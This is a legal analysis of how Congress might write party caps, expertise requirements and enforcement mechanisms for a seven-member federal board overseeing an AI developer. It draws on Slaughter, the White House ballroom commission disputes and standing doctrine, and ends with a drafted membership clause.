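The First Amendment objection to a party cap on an AI board is weaker than the objection to Delaware's rules, because board members would make policy. Presidents' conduct supports this. PBS's *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting* reported that, after Trump removed the Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, the White House said he could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the work. If political agreement matters enough to justify firing a member, it is hard to argue that Congress must ignore party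 when it designs the board.

A plain cap also treats all parties alike and lets independents compete for every seat. Reserving three seats for the other major party would exclude independents from those seats, as Delaware did. Michigan's redistricting commission does include independents, with four Democrats, four Republicans and five members affiliated with neither party. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit refused a request to block the commission on First Amendment grounds.

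Counting people as members of a party they have left raises a smaller problem. The clause suggested earlier for an AI board would count any party membership in the three years before nomination. Congress can justify that period as a way to stop people from switching parties just to qualify for a seat, but a ten-year period would penalize many people who had sincerely changed their minds.

### A party cap on a federal court

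The Court of International Trade, a federal court that hears disputes over customs and tariffs, has nine judges, and no more than five may belong to the same party. Adam Rappaport called this rule "Unconstitutional Under Any Separation of Powers Theory" in the title of a 2001 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review.

The claim is ambitious because the main theories often lead to different results. Formalists object when one branch takes any part of a power the Constitution gives to another. Functionalists tolerate some overlap if each branch can still do its job. *All the President's Men* associates them with support for Taft's generous approach to qualifications. A rule fails even the functionalist test only if it interferes a good deal with the President or serves very little purpose.

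The cap on that court may well fail both tests, but an AI board differs from the court in two ways. The court's judges serve for life, so a President cannot undo an appointment that the cap pushed him into. Judges are also supposed to apply the law the same way whatever their party, so it is hard to argue that their work requires a political mix. A reader could therefore accept Rappaport's conclusion and still consider a cap constitutional for board members who make political choices and whom the President can remove at will.

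### What the government has done since *Slaughter*

There is no known lawsuit or ruling since June 2026 on the validity of a federal party cap, and the Justice Department has not announced a new position. The Office of Legal Counsel published twelve opinions between the *Slaughter* decision and late November. None is about party caps, judging by their titles and summaries on the Justice Department's *Opinions* page and the office's own list.

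The office's older opinions are inconsistent. The 1989 memorandum, which the office later replaced, rejected party quotas. But in 2004 the office advised on how to apply the Civil Rights Commission's party cap, which would have been unnecessary if it had considered the cap void.

One recent opinion suggests how the office might proceed if it concluded that party caps were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Foreign Service Grievance Board's Oversight Authority* (2026) concerns a board that hears diplomats' complaints about matters such as dismissal. The board's decisions were final, and the Secretary of State could remove its members only for cause. The office concluded that this violated the Appointments Clause and told the State Department to stop enforcing the provisions that made the decisions final, without waiting for a court to strike them down.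 However, the office was able to rely on a 2021 Supreme Court decision about very similar powers, and there is no such decision about party caps.

The White House has not publicly argued that caps are invalid. In June 2026, Senate Democrats (2026) complained that many bipartisan bodies no longer had a single Democratic member. According to FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats and White House Clash Over Bipartisan-Agency Vacancies*, the White House replied on July 9 that *Slaughter* answered much of the complaint. The White House also said that Trump had nominated Democrats to several posts, and that it had asked for Democratic names for the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission but received none. It would have had no legal need to ask for those names if it thought the caps were void.

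Trump's latest choice for the FCC also stays within the numerical limit, according to Fierce Network's *Trump FCC pick Danielle Thumann puts FCC partisan balance in spotlight*. A court test would be more likely if a President nominated someone beyond the limit and the Senate confirmed that person, as Sharfman and Morgan proposed, but someone with standing would still have to sue.

### Applying the arguments to an AI board

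The table compares four versions of a party rule for a seven-member AI board whose members exercise executive power. Unless otherwise noted, the President can remove the members at will.

| Rule | Appointments Clause | First Amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than four members from one party | Defensible, though without an early precedent | Weak objection |
| The same cap, with five members needed to release a model | More exposed, because the President needs an outsider to take part | Weak objection |
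| The same cap, with for-cause protection | Very exposed, and the protection itself would probably fail | Weak objection |
| Three seats reserved for the other major party | Very exposed, because only opponents can fill those seats | Serious objection, because independents are excluded |

The board's business role helps the defense somewhat, because the party caps at the Postal Service, Amtrak and the Export-Import Bank show that a mixed board running an enterprise is not new. But those examples are only modern practice. A defender would do better to identify the decisions in which the developer could help one party and explain why the board needs outsiders for them.

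The five-member rule for releases is harder to defend. Roberts recalled in *Slaughter* that most early state governors could act only with the consent of a council, and that the Constitutional Convention rejected this model for the President. Charles Pinckney warned the delegates, "Give him an able Council and it will thwart him". The President's lawyers could say that an outsider who blocks a release by staying away does much the same. Congress could meet part of this objection by counting members as taking part if they had proper notice and chose not to attend, so that outsiders would keep the right to be present but could not stop a vote.

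That change would not help a President who had fired every outsider. Kelliher suggests in Notice & Comment that a President might challenge fixed quorums themselves by arguing that using the removal power should not disable an agency. If a court agreed, it could strike down the fixed quorum and let a majority of the remaining members act. The AI board would still have its party cap, but four members from one party could release a model on their own.

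Congress should also decide what happens if a court strikes down the cap. In the NRA case, the appeals court relied on a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a statute when one part fails. The court removed the two congressional officials and left the other members in place. A similar clause would keep an AI board running, but perhaps with seven members from the President's party. Executive Functions argues that neither party would have agreed to an FEC that a President controlled. If Congress has the same objection to a President controlling an AI board, it could provide that the board's most politically sensitive powers end if the cap is struck down.

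Military uses pose the greatest difficulty. In 1979, the Office of Legal Counsel expressed doubts about party rules for the Cabinet. Those doubts could extend to a board that decides which models the armed forces may use, since that is closer to the Cabinet's work. The Office began its analysis of the diplomats' grievance board with the President's power over foreign relations, although that board only handled personnel disputes. It would surely give more weight to the Commander in Chief's powers if the absence of an outsider on the board kept a new model from the military during a war.

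Congress could avoid that conflict by letting the Secretary of Defense decide on military access without a board vote. The party cap would then apply mainly to civilian decisions, where the case for it is stronger. But members from outside the President's party would lose their vote on some of the most dangerous uses of the developer's models. Congress could at least require the Secretary to tell every board member with the necessary clearance, whatever their party, about each military release.

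## Who can enforce the requirements when a President ignores them

A statute that sets qualifications for an office often provides no penalty for a President who ignores them. The Senate can refuse to confirm an unqualified nominee. If it confirms the nominee anyway, or has no vote on the appointment, someone has to persuade a court to enforce the qualifications.

### The Senate

Sharfman and Morgan think a President may disregard party caps, but they accept that the Senate is the most direct obstacle to doing so. The Senate can act without a plaintiff or proof of injury. Senators can reject a nominee who lacks a qualification without first deciding whether Congress had the power to require it, though nothing obliges them to reject the nominee.

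The 1997 law requiring a federal appeals judge from every state failed for this reason. Senator Daniel Akaka of Hawaii, one of its sponsors, hoped it would "remove political pressure" to favor nominees from populous states. President Clinton and the Senate then put eleven judges from other states on the federal appeals court covering Hawaii, five of them from California, according to *All the President's Men*. Hawaii did not get a judge of its own until 2002. North Carolina also lost its only active judge despite the law.

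The law was easy to ignore because its requirement applies to each court as a whole and has no deadline. A senator could vote for one Californian after another and still expect the next nominee to come from Hawaii. Congress could prevent the same delay on an AI board by attaching the safety expertise requirement to particular seats, so that senators would know which nominees had to meet it.

Eli Nachmany, one of the scholars who think Congress may not set qualifications for principal officers, proposed in 2020 to challenge such statutes through confirmation votes. The Constitution gives these appointments to the President and the Senate. If both choose someone whom a statute excludes, they jointly reject the statute as a limit on their shared power. The appointee takes office, and anyone who objects has to defend the statute in court.

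A vote like that can start a dispute over a nominee's qualifications without resolving it. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot change the law by itself, so a Senate vote neither suspends a valid qualification nor determines whether a qualification is valid. A confirmation may also reveal little about senators' views of the statute, because some may believe that the nominee qualifies and others may not have checked, as probably happened with FEMA's Cameron Hamilton.

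Senators have more reason to examine a nominee's qualifications when the President belongs to the other party, as will happen when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Joseph Kelliher, writing in Notice & Comment, expects divided government to produce better-qualified commissioners than unified government, because the President's opponents can refuse nominees whose only qualification is loyalty. That seems right, though the pressure comes more from party rivalry than from the statute. The same senators might reject a well-qualified nominee for party reasons, or accept a weak one in exchange for a seat they want.

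Even a Senate that opposes the President has no vote on acting officials or on appointments that Congress has left to the President alone. It also cannot take back a confirmation, and removing an officer by impeachment requires a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

### Who could sue

A court will hear a challenge only from someone with standing. The Supreme Court restated the main test in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), a case about President Trump's White House ballroom. The plaintiff's injury must be "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent", and distress at the government's actions does not count. Four kinds of plaintiff might try to enforce a membership requirement.

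Suppose the President gives an AI safety seat to a friend with no technical background. An experienced engineer who wanted the seat has suffered little legal injury because, as Sharfman and Morgan point out, nobody has a legal right to a presidential nomination. Even if a court removed the friend, the President could choose someone other than the engineer.

**A regulated company.** A company under investigation has more at stake, but Sharfman and Morgan think it would find it "almost impossible" to prove that five Republican commissioners had treated it differently than three Republicans and two Democrats would have. They may overstate the difficulty, because the D.C. Circuit did not demand that kind of proof in the National Rifle Association's case, though it still declined to rule on the party cap. If the President violated an expertise requirement, a company could argue that the law entitled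 it to a decision by people who met the requirement, regardless of the outcome.

An outvoted board member might be able to sue if an ineligible colleague cast the deciding vote, but probably not if the result would have been the same without that colleague. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the Supreme Court allowed Kansas state senators to sue after they split 20–20 on a constitutional amendment and the lieutenant governor broke the tie, which they argued he had no right to do. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Court held that members of Congress who had voted against a law and lost could not sue to challenge it. Neither case involved a federal board, and after *Slaughter* the President could fire a member for suing.

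Someone directly harmed by a board's decision, such as a person who loses a job, contract or permit, has the kind of injury that courts recognize most easily. This plaintiff need not care who sits on the board, and might raise the issue only as one more reason to cancel the decision.

### Quo warranto

An older action, quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), lets a court decide whether a person has the right to hold an office and remove them if they don't. It could be used to challenge an appointee's qualifications. But under District of Columbia law, which covers federal offices there, the Attorney General and the local US attorney get the first chance to bring the action, and both work for the President who made the appointment.

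If they refuse, an "interested person" can ask the court for permission to proceed. The Supreme Court read those words narrowly in *Newman v. United States ex rel. Frizzell* (1915). President Woodrow Wilson had appointed Oliver Newman as one of the commissioners who then governed Washington, and a local taxpayer argued that Newman had not lived there for the three years the law required. The Court ruled against the taxpayer without deciding whether Newman qualified. It held that a private challenger must have a personal interest in the office itself, beyond the interest every citizen has in lawful government.

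Hardly anyone would have that kind of interest in a seat on an AI board. The person best placed to sue is a member whose term has expired but who may stay until a successor takes over. That member could argue that an unqualified successor never validly filled the seat. The President could defeat the claim by dismissing the old member before appointing the successor.

Even a successful challenge might not undo what the board had already done, because courts sometimes uphold the acts of officials whose appointments later prove defective.

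### Three White House officials on a planning commission

The National Capital Planning Commission approves or rejects federal building projects in Washington, including the buildings' location, height and size. Under Title 40 of the U.S. Code, seven of the commission's twelve members serve because of other offices they hold. The other five must be "citizens with experience in city or regional planning". The President appoints three and the mayor of Washington appoints two. The statute does not require the Senate's consent.

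On July 9, 2025, President Trump removed the three members of the National Capital Planning Commission whom President Biden had appointed. Those removed included a former chair of a county planning board and an architectural historian. Trump replaced them with three White House officials: staff secretary William Scharf, deputy chief of staff James Blair, and Stuart Levenbach of the budget office. Scharf became chair.

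Golinger (2026) made the case against Blair, Levenbach and Scharf in *Trump's Three Ballroom Stooges*, written for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed the ballroom. Blair had spent his career in political campaigns and said nothing about his qualifications when he introduced himself to the commission. Levenbach, a marine ecologist by training, mentioned his work on construction budgets and environmental permits. Scharf told the commission that he had dealt with "permitting and planning issues" as policy director to Missouri's governor, and called this, "I guess, my most relevant experience". Golinger found no mention of planning in the account Scharf gave of that job when he later ran for attorney general of Missouri.

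The critics have the better argument about Blair. The other two cases are closer, because the statute does not define "experience" or set a number of years, and a lawyer could argue that some work on permits is enough. The backgrounds of the mayor's appointees also weaken the claim that the seats belong to professional planners. The commission's website describes one as the head of a computer and telecommunications business who once chaired the city council, and the other as a retired university administrator who had overseen compliance with a campus plan.

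The government could argue in its defense that the President may appoint federal officers without any restrictions. The Justice Department has made this argument in several court filings, according to Raw Story's *Trump's ballroom plans head for a reckoning as legal roadblock looms*, which summarizes a Washington Post report. This argument goes further than the Office of Legal Counsel's 1989 memorandum, which objected only to qualifications for principal officers.

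The argument is especially weak for this commission because the President appoints its members without the Senate. They can therefore be at most inferior officers, and even Volokh accepts qualifications for such officers. A ruling upholding the planning requirement would thus not guarantee that a similar requirement for an AI board was valid, but a ruling against it would strongly suggest that the AI board's requirement was invalid.

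### The ballroom vote

The commission became important because Trump wanted to replace the East Wing of the White House with a 90,000-square-foot building with a ballroom. The government demolished the East Wing before submitting the plans to the commission. The day before the commission's hearing on March 5, 2026, Golinger urged the three officials not to vote, warning that their participation could jeopardize the decision's validity.

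The National Capital Planning Commission heard public testimony on March 5 and postponed its vote until April 2, according to its announcement, *NCPC Will Take Action on the East Wing Modernization Project* (2026). It then approved the preliminary and final plans together. *Capital Planning Commission Approves Trump's White House Ballroom Amid Legal Battle* (Hickman, 2026) reported a vote of 8–1. Phil Mendelson, the city council chairman, cast the only vote against. The mayor's two appointees voted "present", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's White House ballroom gets final approval* (2026).

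Without the three officials' votes, the plans would still have passed by at least 5–1, so Mendelson could not have argued, as the Kansas senators did, that someone with no right to vote had decided the result. Any other challenger would have had to argue that the officials' presence made the decision invalid regardless of the count, for example because Scharf had chaired the commission.

No court is known to have ruled on whether the three could lawfully serve. A lawsuit over the ballroom reached the Supreme Court, but it was about a different complaint.

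### The Commission of Fine Arts

A similar dispute arose over the members of the Commission of Fine Arts, which also had to review the ballroom. When Congress created the commission in 1910, it told Presidents to appoint "well-qualified judges of the fine arts". Trump dismissed its members in October 2025. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Biden had fired Trump's appointees to both commissions in 2021.

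The Commission of Fine Arts lacked a quorum for a time. The Star Tribune's *Trump quietly appoints 4 members to commission* reports that a White House official disclosed four new appointments, which would restore the quorum, in papers filed in the ballroom lawsuit. The commission later listed seven new members in all (Commission of Fine Arts, 2026), including Chamberlain Harris, Trump's 26-year-old executive assistant. Former commissioners told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they could not recall a member with so little experience of the arts.

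James McCrery, another new member, is an architecture professor and had served on the commission before, so he easily met the requirement. He had also led the ballroom project until Trump replaced him late in 2025. A qualification clause doesn't prevent a conflict like this, and on an AI board the people with the best technical credentials may have built the systems they are judging. The board needs a separate rule that bars members from decisions about their own past work.

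The fine-arts commission approved the ballroom on February 19, 2026, at a meeting that was supposed to cover only the design. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An arts panel made up of Trump appointees* (2026) reported that observers had expected the final vote a month later. Anyone who had planned to challenge the members before the final vote lost the chance.

### How the courts handled the ballroom

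The nonprofit National Trust for Historic Preservation sued in December 2025. In February, a judge denied its first request to stop the work, on procedural grounds. It tried again on March 5, and on March 31 the judge ordered most above-ground construction to stop because Congress had probably not authorized it. The order came two days before the planning commission's vote and did not depend on who sat on the commission.

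An appeals court suspended the order on April 17 and upheld it on August 7. On August 31 the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend it again because the Trust probably lacked standing. The majority did not decide whether the project was legal.

The Trust had relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who expected to visit the area around the White House about once a month. She said the new building's scale would spoil her experience of the area. The majority called this distaste rather than injury, and held that her expertise gave her no special right to sue. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that the Court had earlier accepted a wish to look at a crocodile as sufficient reason to sue, and that a wish to look at the White House should count at least as much.

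The majority seems to have feared that a ruling for Hoagland would let anyone challenge any change to the look of government property, according to Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026), which criticizes the decision. The part of the decision about expertise matters most for an AI board, because a leading safety researcher alarmed to see unqualified people approving a powerful model would have no better claim to sue than anyone else who was alarmed.

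The delay mattered as much as the result. News From The States reported that the government told the justices the project was 65 percent complete by mid-August, with a structure reaching 70 feet high and five stories underground. The majority also gave weight to officials' statements that stopping work would harm national security, even though the judge's order already allowed any construction that was strictly necessary for security. A President defending an AI board's decision would make the same kind of statement.

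A later case moved much faster. In October 2026 the government told a court that it might start building a 250-foot arch near Arlington National Cemetery on the day the planning commission approved it. The District of Columbia and Virginia, in their *Complaint* (2026), accused the government of trying to "outrun judicial review". A judge put the arch on hold immediately after the commission approved it in early November (Stoilas, 2026, *Judge puts Trump's arch project on hold despite commission's approval*).

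The plaintiffs in the arch dispute also claim injuries that are harder to dismiss as distaste. The District and Virginia expect traffic jams, polluted runoff, slower emergency services and costs they could never recover. Nine members of the Kennedy family object in Democracy Defenders Fund's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the arch would cast a shadow over their relatives' graves. The family's connection to the site is much more personal than Hoagland's to the White House, but part of their complaint is still about a view, so the August ruling could weaken their case.

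### Who could challenge an AI board

When a commission regulates a company, the company has both a reason to sue and the money to do it. An AI board would run the developer, so the developer would not sue over the board's decisions. Other plaintiffs would have to come forward:

| Decision by a board with unqualified members | Possible plaintiff | Chance of standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancels a customer's access to a model | The customer | Good, if it loses business or a contract |
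| Dismisses the head of safety testing | The person dismissed | Good |
| Releases a model that competes with a rival's product | The rival developer | Fair, if it can show lost sales |
| Releases a model that researchers consider dangerous | Researchers or members of the public | Poor until someone suffers harm or is about to |

Safety expertise matters most for the decision to release a dangerous model, which is also the decision plaintiffs would have the most trouble challenging. The danger might be serious but spread across millions of people, none of whom could show that they were likely to be harmed. A rival company might get into court more easily, but it would be suing to protect its sales and might drop the case in return for a commercial agreement.

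Congress can give people a right to sue, but it cannot excuse them from showing a concrete injury. It could improve the odds by naming plaintiffs who are likely to have one. A state that must pay to protect its hospitals and power grid from a new model's hacking abilities could cite those costs, as Virginia cites the cost of traffic around the arch. Congress could also give each board member a right to have only qualified members' votes counted when the board votes on releasing a model. That would strengthen the case of a member who was outvoted because of an ineligible vote, though courts might still treat it as an internal dispute.

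Challenging the appointment as soon as the unqualified member takes office would spare the developer months of doubt about its decisions. But the member would not yet have voted on anything, so almost nobody would have an injury to sue over. A strict deadline for challenging appointments could therefore pass before anyone was able to sue.

### How soon a court could act

A developer can release a model in minutes. A court can later order the developer to withdraw access if the model runs only on the developer's own computers, but no order can bring back the copies if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

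The arch shows that a judge can act at once when opponents know the date of a decision and have their papers ready. Congress could create those conditions for an AI board by requiring public notice before a major release takes effect. The notice would name the members who voted and state the qualifications each expert member relies on. Thirty days' notice would be a reasonable starting point, since the judge in the ballroom case took 26 days to rule on the Trust's second request, but it would leave little time for appeals. The statute would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and a President might try to describe an ordinary release as an urgent fix.

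Notice would also reach banks, hospitals and foreign governments that never go to court. They might hesitate to build on a model if a court could later find its approval invalid. Senator Wyden's warning about licenses from an all-Republican FCC relied on a similar worry. Hesitation among these users could cost the developer money long before a judge ruled, which gives a President some reason to fill the expert seats properly.

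Congress can enforce the requirements through its control of spending, without anyone having to sue. It already forbids agencies to pay noncitizens in many federal jobs, and it could forbid the board to pay a member who does not meet the requirements of the seat, or to spend anything on a release that such a member's vote decided. Officials who knowingly spend money without an appropriation can face prosecution, so some might refuse to make the payments. But prosecutors work for the President, a wealthy appointee could serve without pay, and the President's lawyers would argue that the ban is an unconstitutional qualification in another form. The ban also would not stop a release that the developer could fund from its own sales, so Congress would have to apply it to that revenue as well as to Treasury money.

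## A complete membership clause for a seven-member AI board, worked through

A President has to satisfy all of a board's membership requirements at once, though lawyers usually argue about them one at a time. The five-member National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, has a modest combined clause. According to the Congressional Research Service, at least three members must have technical qualifications in fields such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering, and no more than three may come from the same party.

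A first draft for an AI board might add security and financial rules to that pattern:

> (a) The Board shall have seven members, whom the President shall appoint with the advice and consent of the Senate.
>
> (b) Three members shall each have five years' experience in building AI systems or making them safe.
>
> (c) Two other members shall each have five years' experience in national security.
>
> (d) No more than four members may belong to the same political party.
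>
> (e) Every member shall be a United States citizen and eligible for a Top Secret clearance.
>
> (f) The President may not appoint anyone with a financial interest in an AI company.

Two seats have no experience requirement. They are less open than they look, because the last three lines apply to them too.

### Each line by itself

In the table, the permissive reading is West's, which accepts every qualification. The middle reading is the minimum-capacity test from *All the President's Men*, and the strict reading is Volokh's, which rejects all qualifications for principal officers. A court would probably start with Taft's test in *Myers*, which falls between the permissive and middle readings.

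| Line | Permissive | Taft | Middle | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Seven members | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| (b) Three AI experts | Valid | Valid | Doubtful | Invalid |
| (c) Two security members | Valid | Valid | Doubtful | Invalid |
| (d) Party cap | Valid | Defensible if balance bears on the board's work | Invalid | Invalid |
| (e) Citizenship and clearance | Valid | Valid | Probably valid if every member needs secrets | Invalid |
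| (f) Financial interests | Valid | Probably valid if Congress defines "AI company" narrowly | Valid in part | Invalid as a bar on appointment |

Judges have made passing remarks supporting both sides. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in a 1986 case about the Comptroller General that it is "entirely proper for Congress to specify the qualifications for an office" it has created. The D.C. Circuit said in 1998 that "there are constitutional limits" to the qualifications Congress can impose. That remark contradicts the permissive reading but doesn't specify the limits.

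The expert requirement is more open to challenge than its modest wording suggests. *All the President's Men* argues that nearly all principal officers are generalists who direct other people's work, so they don't need particular technical skills. This board's design supports that argument, because four of its seven members would vote on releases without having AI experience. The early record supports it too. The note finds that before 1855 Congress required only one kind of qualification of principal officers, legal training. It set none for the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Treasury, though both jobs called for specialized knowledge.

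A drafter can answer by giving the experts a duty that requires their experience, like the review of safety evaluations suggested earlier. As *All the President's Men* points out, even Volokh accepts that duties can limit whom a President may choose. If Congress required the Solicitor General to argue cases in court personally, a President would have to choose a lawyer, even though the statute didn't say so. A President could still nominate someone incapable of reviewing a safety evaluation, but senators could ask at the hearing whether the nominee is able to do it.

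The clearance rule does surprisingly well under the middle reading. The note gives a clearance requirement as an example of a valid qualification for a Cabinet officer who needs top secret information to do the job. But the rule does little to limit a President whose own officials grant the clearances.

Taken literally, the financial line would exclude almost anyone with a retirement fund, since most broad stock funds hold shares in companies that develop AI. It also applies too early. Federal tax law lets officials who sell assets for ethics reasons postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, but someone who sold before taking office would generally miss that benefit. For an early employee of an AI company, the tax could be enormous.

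Congress could fix both faults by requiring members to sell direct holdings soon after they take office. This would also help constitutionally, because *All the President's Men* distinguishes limits on whom a President may appoint from rules about what officers do afterward. Its example of the second kind is the rule that district judges live in their districts, which seems to apply only once they are judges. With some exceptions, a federal criminal law already bars executive officials from taking part in matters that affect their own investments, so a member who kept a large stake in the developer could hardly vote on anything. For that reason, the middle reading would also allow a narrow bar on appointment.

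### All the lines at once

Each line removes some candidates from those the previous lines have left. The number remaining is

$$N \times c \times s \times p \times w$$

where *N* is the number of people with the required experience, *c* is the share who are citizens, *s* the share of those who could get a clearance, *p* the share of the remainder whose party still has room, and *w* the share of those who would sell their shares.

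The next table uses illustrative figures to show the method. The broad version uses the expert line as drafted. The narrow version requires experts to have led safety research at a frontier AI developer and to have left the industry at least two years ago. Both versions assume four members of the President's party already sit on the board and half the experts belong to that party.

| Condition (all figures are illustrations) | Assumed share | Broad version | Narrow version |
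| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the required experience | – | 10,000 | 240 |
| Is a US citizen | 60% | 6,000 | 144 |
| Could get a clearance | 75% | 4,500 | 108 |
| Left the industry two years ago | One-sixth, narrow version only | 4,500 | 18 |
| Belongs to a party with room, or to none | 50% | 2,250 | 9 |
| Would sell their shares | One-third | 750 | 3 |

The broad version leaves 750 people for three seats. Three people remain under the narrow version, so the President would have to appoint all of them or leave a seat empty.

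The last row excludes people who are unwilling to sell, which is different from being ineligible. A government lawyer defending the clause would count all nine candidates, since anyone can choose to sell. A challenger would say that Akerman's "ample room for choice" means a choice among people who might actually take the job. The challenger has a point when the statute itself makes the job expensive to accept, but even nine candidates for three seats would probably fail Akerman's standard.

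The real fractions would also depend on each other more than this multiplication suggests. People with the most experience at frontier companies probably own the most stock, so the last step could remove more of the best candidates than the one-third figure implies. People who already work for the government may have less stock to sell and be more likely to qualify for a clearance.

This kind of narrowing has left only one eligible person before. *All the President's Men* says that Judge Adam Carson was the only person who met all the conditions in Congress's 1916 clause for the Army's legal department, and he got the job. Several of those conditions would have looked reasonable as qualifications for a military lawyer.

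The executive branch also has reason to consider the combined effect of the requirements. In its 1996 memorandum on the separation of powers, the Office of Legal Counsel warned that laws that are valid in isolation can cause constitutional problems in combination with similar ones, such as when accumulated reporting duties slow the executive down. The office thought the executive should object before such a bill passes, because courts might never see the law in its full context. It did not apply this reasoning to qualifications, but its lawyers could easily do so. A committee that publishes its own estimate of the candidate pool would be better prepared for that objection.

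### The trap of order

Under a party cap, the number of eligible candidates depends on who is already on the board. Suppose a Democratic President fills the easier seats first, putting Democrats in the two security seats and the two open seats. Those four appointments reach the cap, so all three expert seats must go to people outside the party. On the illustrative figures for the broad version, this cuts the number of legally eligible experts from 4,500 to 2,250, because the 2,250 Democrats among them can no longer be appointed.

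If the President had filled the expert seats first, all three experts could have been Democrats. The party limit would then have restricted the choices for the security and open seats, for which far more people qualify. The clause and the total number of Democrats would have been the same.

The first sequence is bad for safety as well as for the President. Every AI expert on the board would be a political outsider, so an objection to releasing a model would look like opposition to the administration.

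An early President can avoid this by filling the expert seats first, but a successor inherits whatever arrangement is in place. The successor can now fire members and start again, with some political damage. But a clause that works only if Presidents keep replacing members is poorly designed, and a challenger can cite it as a good example of a President having almost no acceptable choices.

### Spreading the requirements

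The first draft comes closest to legislative designation when one seat carries several demanding conditions. The remedy is to apply the experience requirements to the board as a whole and let one member satisfy more than one of them. Someone who has spent years protecting AI models from foreign spies could count toward both the AI and the security requirements. Three well-chosen people could then satisfy both requirements, leaving four seats for anyone who meets the general rules.

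Those four seats matter because the draft doesn't require any member to know how to run a company. The Congressional Research Service warns that writing some qualifications into law may lead Presidents and senators to undervalue others. A President could fill the free seats with people who know finance or large organizations.

Whole-board requirements are easy to word badly. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to design evaluations and recommend good practice. It would require the Commerce Secretary to choose outside members from individuals who are experts unaffiliated with AI developers, experts affiliated with them, specialists in evaluation, "and" people with other useful knowledge. Read literally, this requires each member to be both affiliated and unaffiliated. Warner surely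 intends a mix, which the bill could achieve by saying that the members "shall include" someone from each group.

Timing is the other difficulty. The law governing the Surface Transportation Board, which oversees railroads, requires at least two members "at any given time" to have professional standing and knowledge in transportation. One resignation could put that board in breach, and a losing party might then challenge its decisions. Without the phrase "at any given time", a President can keep promising that the next nominee will be the expert, as happened with the law requiring an appeals judge from every state.

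A cap avoids both problems. The statute can say that no more than four members may lack AI experience, instead of requiring three members who have it. On a full board the result is the same. But no resignation can break the rule, and senators can see that confirming a fifth member without AI experience would break it. If Congress also requires five members to take part in a release decision, at least one of them must have AI experience.

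The order of appointments can still limit a President's later choices. A President who appoints four party members without AI experience would need people with AI experience from outside the party for the other three seats. But a President who appoints an extra expert early gains some freedom later, because an expert's departure would not automatically require another expert.

### Gentler tools

Congress can also influence the choice without making anyone ineligible. These tools all have real precedents:

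| Tool | Existing example | What the President can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the President describe each nominee's experience and qualifications to the Senate | Nominate anyone and describe a thin record generously |
| Consultation | Before appointing someone from outside the President's party to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the President must consult that party's congressional leaders | Listen and then ignore the advice |
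| Recommended list | A commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people for Comptroller General | Ask for more names and, arguably, choose someone else |
| Advisory wording | US marshals "should have" at least four years of senior management in law enforcement | Choose someone with less |
| Expert staff | Agencies' chief financial officers must have extensive practical experience of financial management | Choose board members who overrule the staff |

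The 1946 act is the closest historical parallel to an AI statute, since it put a dangerous new technology under a five-member federal commission. It required no scientific background, and only one of President Truman's first five commissioners, the physicist Robert Bacher, was a scientist. Congress gave up any guarantee of expertise, but the duty to explain each nomination still lets the President choose and the Senate judge the choice, so even a strict court would have little reason to object. The remaining risk is the concern about accumulated reporting duties, and one short statement per nominee adds very little to them.

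The privacy board's consultation requirement is weaker than it sounds because it applies only when a President is about to appoint someone from outside the President's party. A President who leaves those seats empty never has to consult anyone. The requirement is fairly safe constitutionally because the other party's leaders cannot veto a name, though the strictest lawyers might still object to any mandatory role for members of Congress before a nomination.

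The Comptroller General's list shows how unclear a "recommendation" can be. *All the President's Men* describes the President as having to nominate from the three names, but the statute refers to recommending people and lets the President request more. A binding list would restrict the President more than most expertise requirements do, while a President could discard a nonbinding one. The Comptroller General also works for Congress, so the office is a poor precedent for a board in the executive branch. An AI statute should have a scientific body write the list and state explicitly that the President may nominate someone who isn't on it.

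Advisory wording has no legal force. In the marshals' statute, Congress wrote that each marshal "shall reside" in the district but only "should have" the management experience, so a court would have trouble reading "should" as a command. Advisory wording is therefore almost immune from challenge. It still gives senators an official standard to cite, though a President with a friendly Senate can disregard it.

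Qualification requirements can bind staff most strongly, so the chief safety officer proposed earlier could face much stricter ones than any board member. But the officer only advises, and a board could ignore the advice or hire someone more agreeable. The statute should therefore require that every member receive the officer's written assessment before a release.

The Senate could also set its own standards. In 2015, the Congressional Research Service reported that the Senate Homeland Security committee had a rule that made a favorable recommendation depend on finding a nominee "affirmatively qualified" by training, education or experience. Such a rule doesn't restrict the President, and senators can interpret it loosely or change it. The same committee later approved Cameron Hamilton for FEMA despite the dispute over his experience.

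### A revised clause

The best clause for an AI board probably combines a few modest requirements with the gentler tools:

> (a) The Board shall have seven members, whom the President shall appoint with the advice and consent of the Senate. Every member shall be a United States citizen.
>
> (b) No more than four members may lack three years' experience in building AI systems or in assessing or reducing serious risks from them.
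>
> (c) No more than five members may lack three years' experience in protecting sensitive technology, assessing foreign technical threats or overseeing the military use of technology.
>
> (d) Work in any sector counts toward these requirements, and one member may satisfy both.
>
> (e) No more than four members may belong to the same political party.
>
> (f) Before a hearing, each nominee shall give the Senate a public account of any experience that counts toward these requirements.
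>
> (g) Within 90 days of taking office, each member shall sell any direct financial interest in a company that develops AI systems, and shall hold none for the rest of the member's service. Diversified funds are exempt.
>
> (h) The Board shall sponsor each member for a security clearance. Failure to obtain or keep one does not end a member's term.
>
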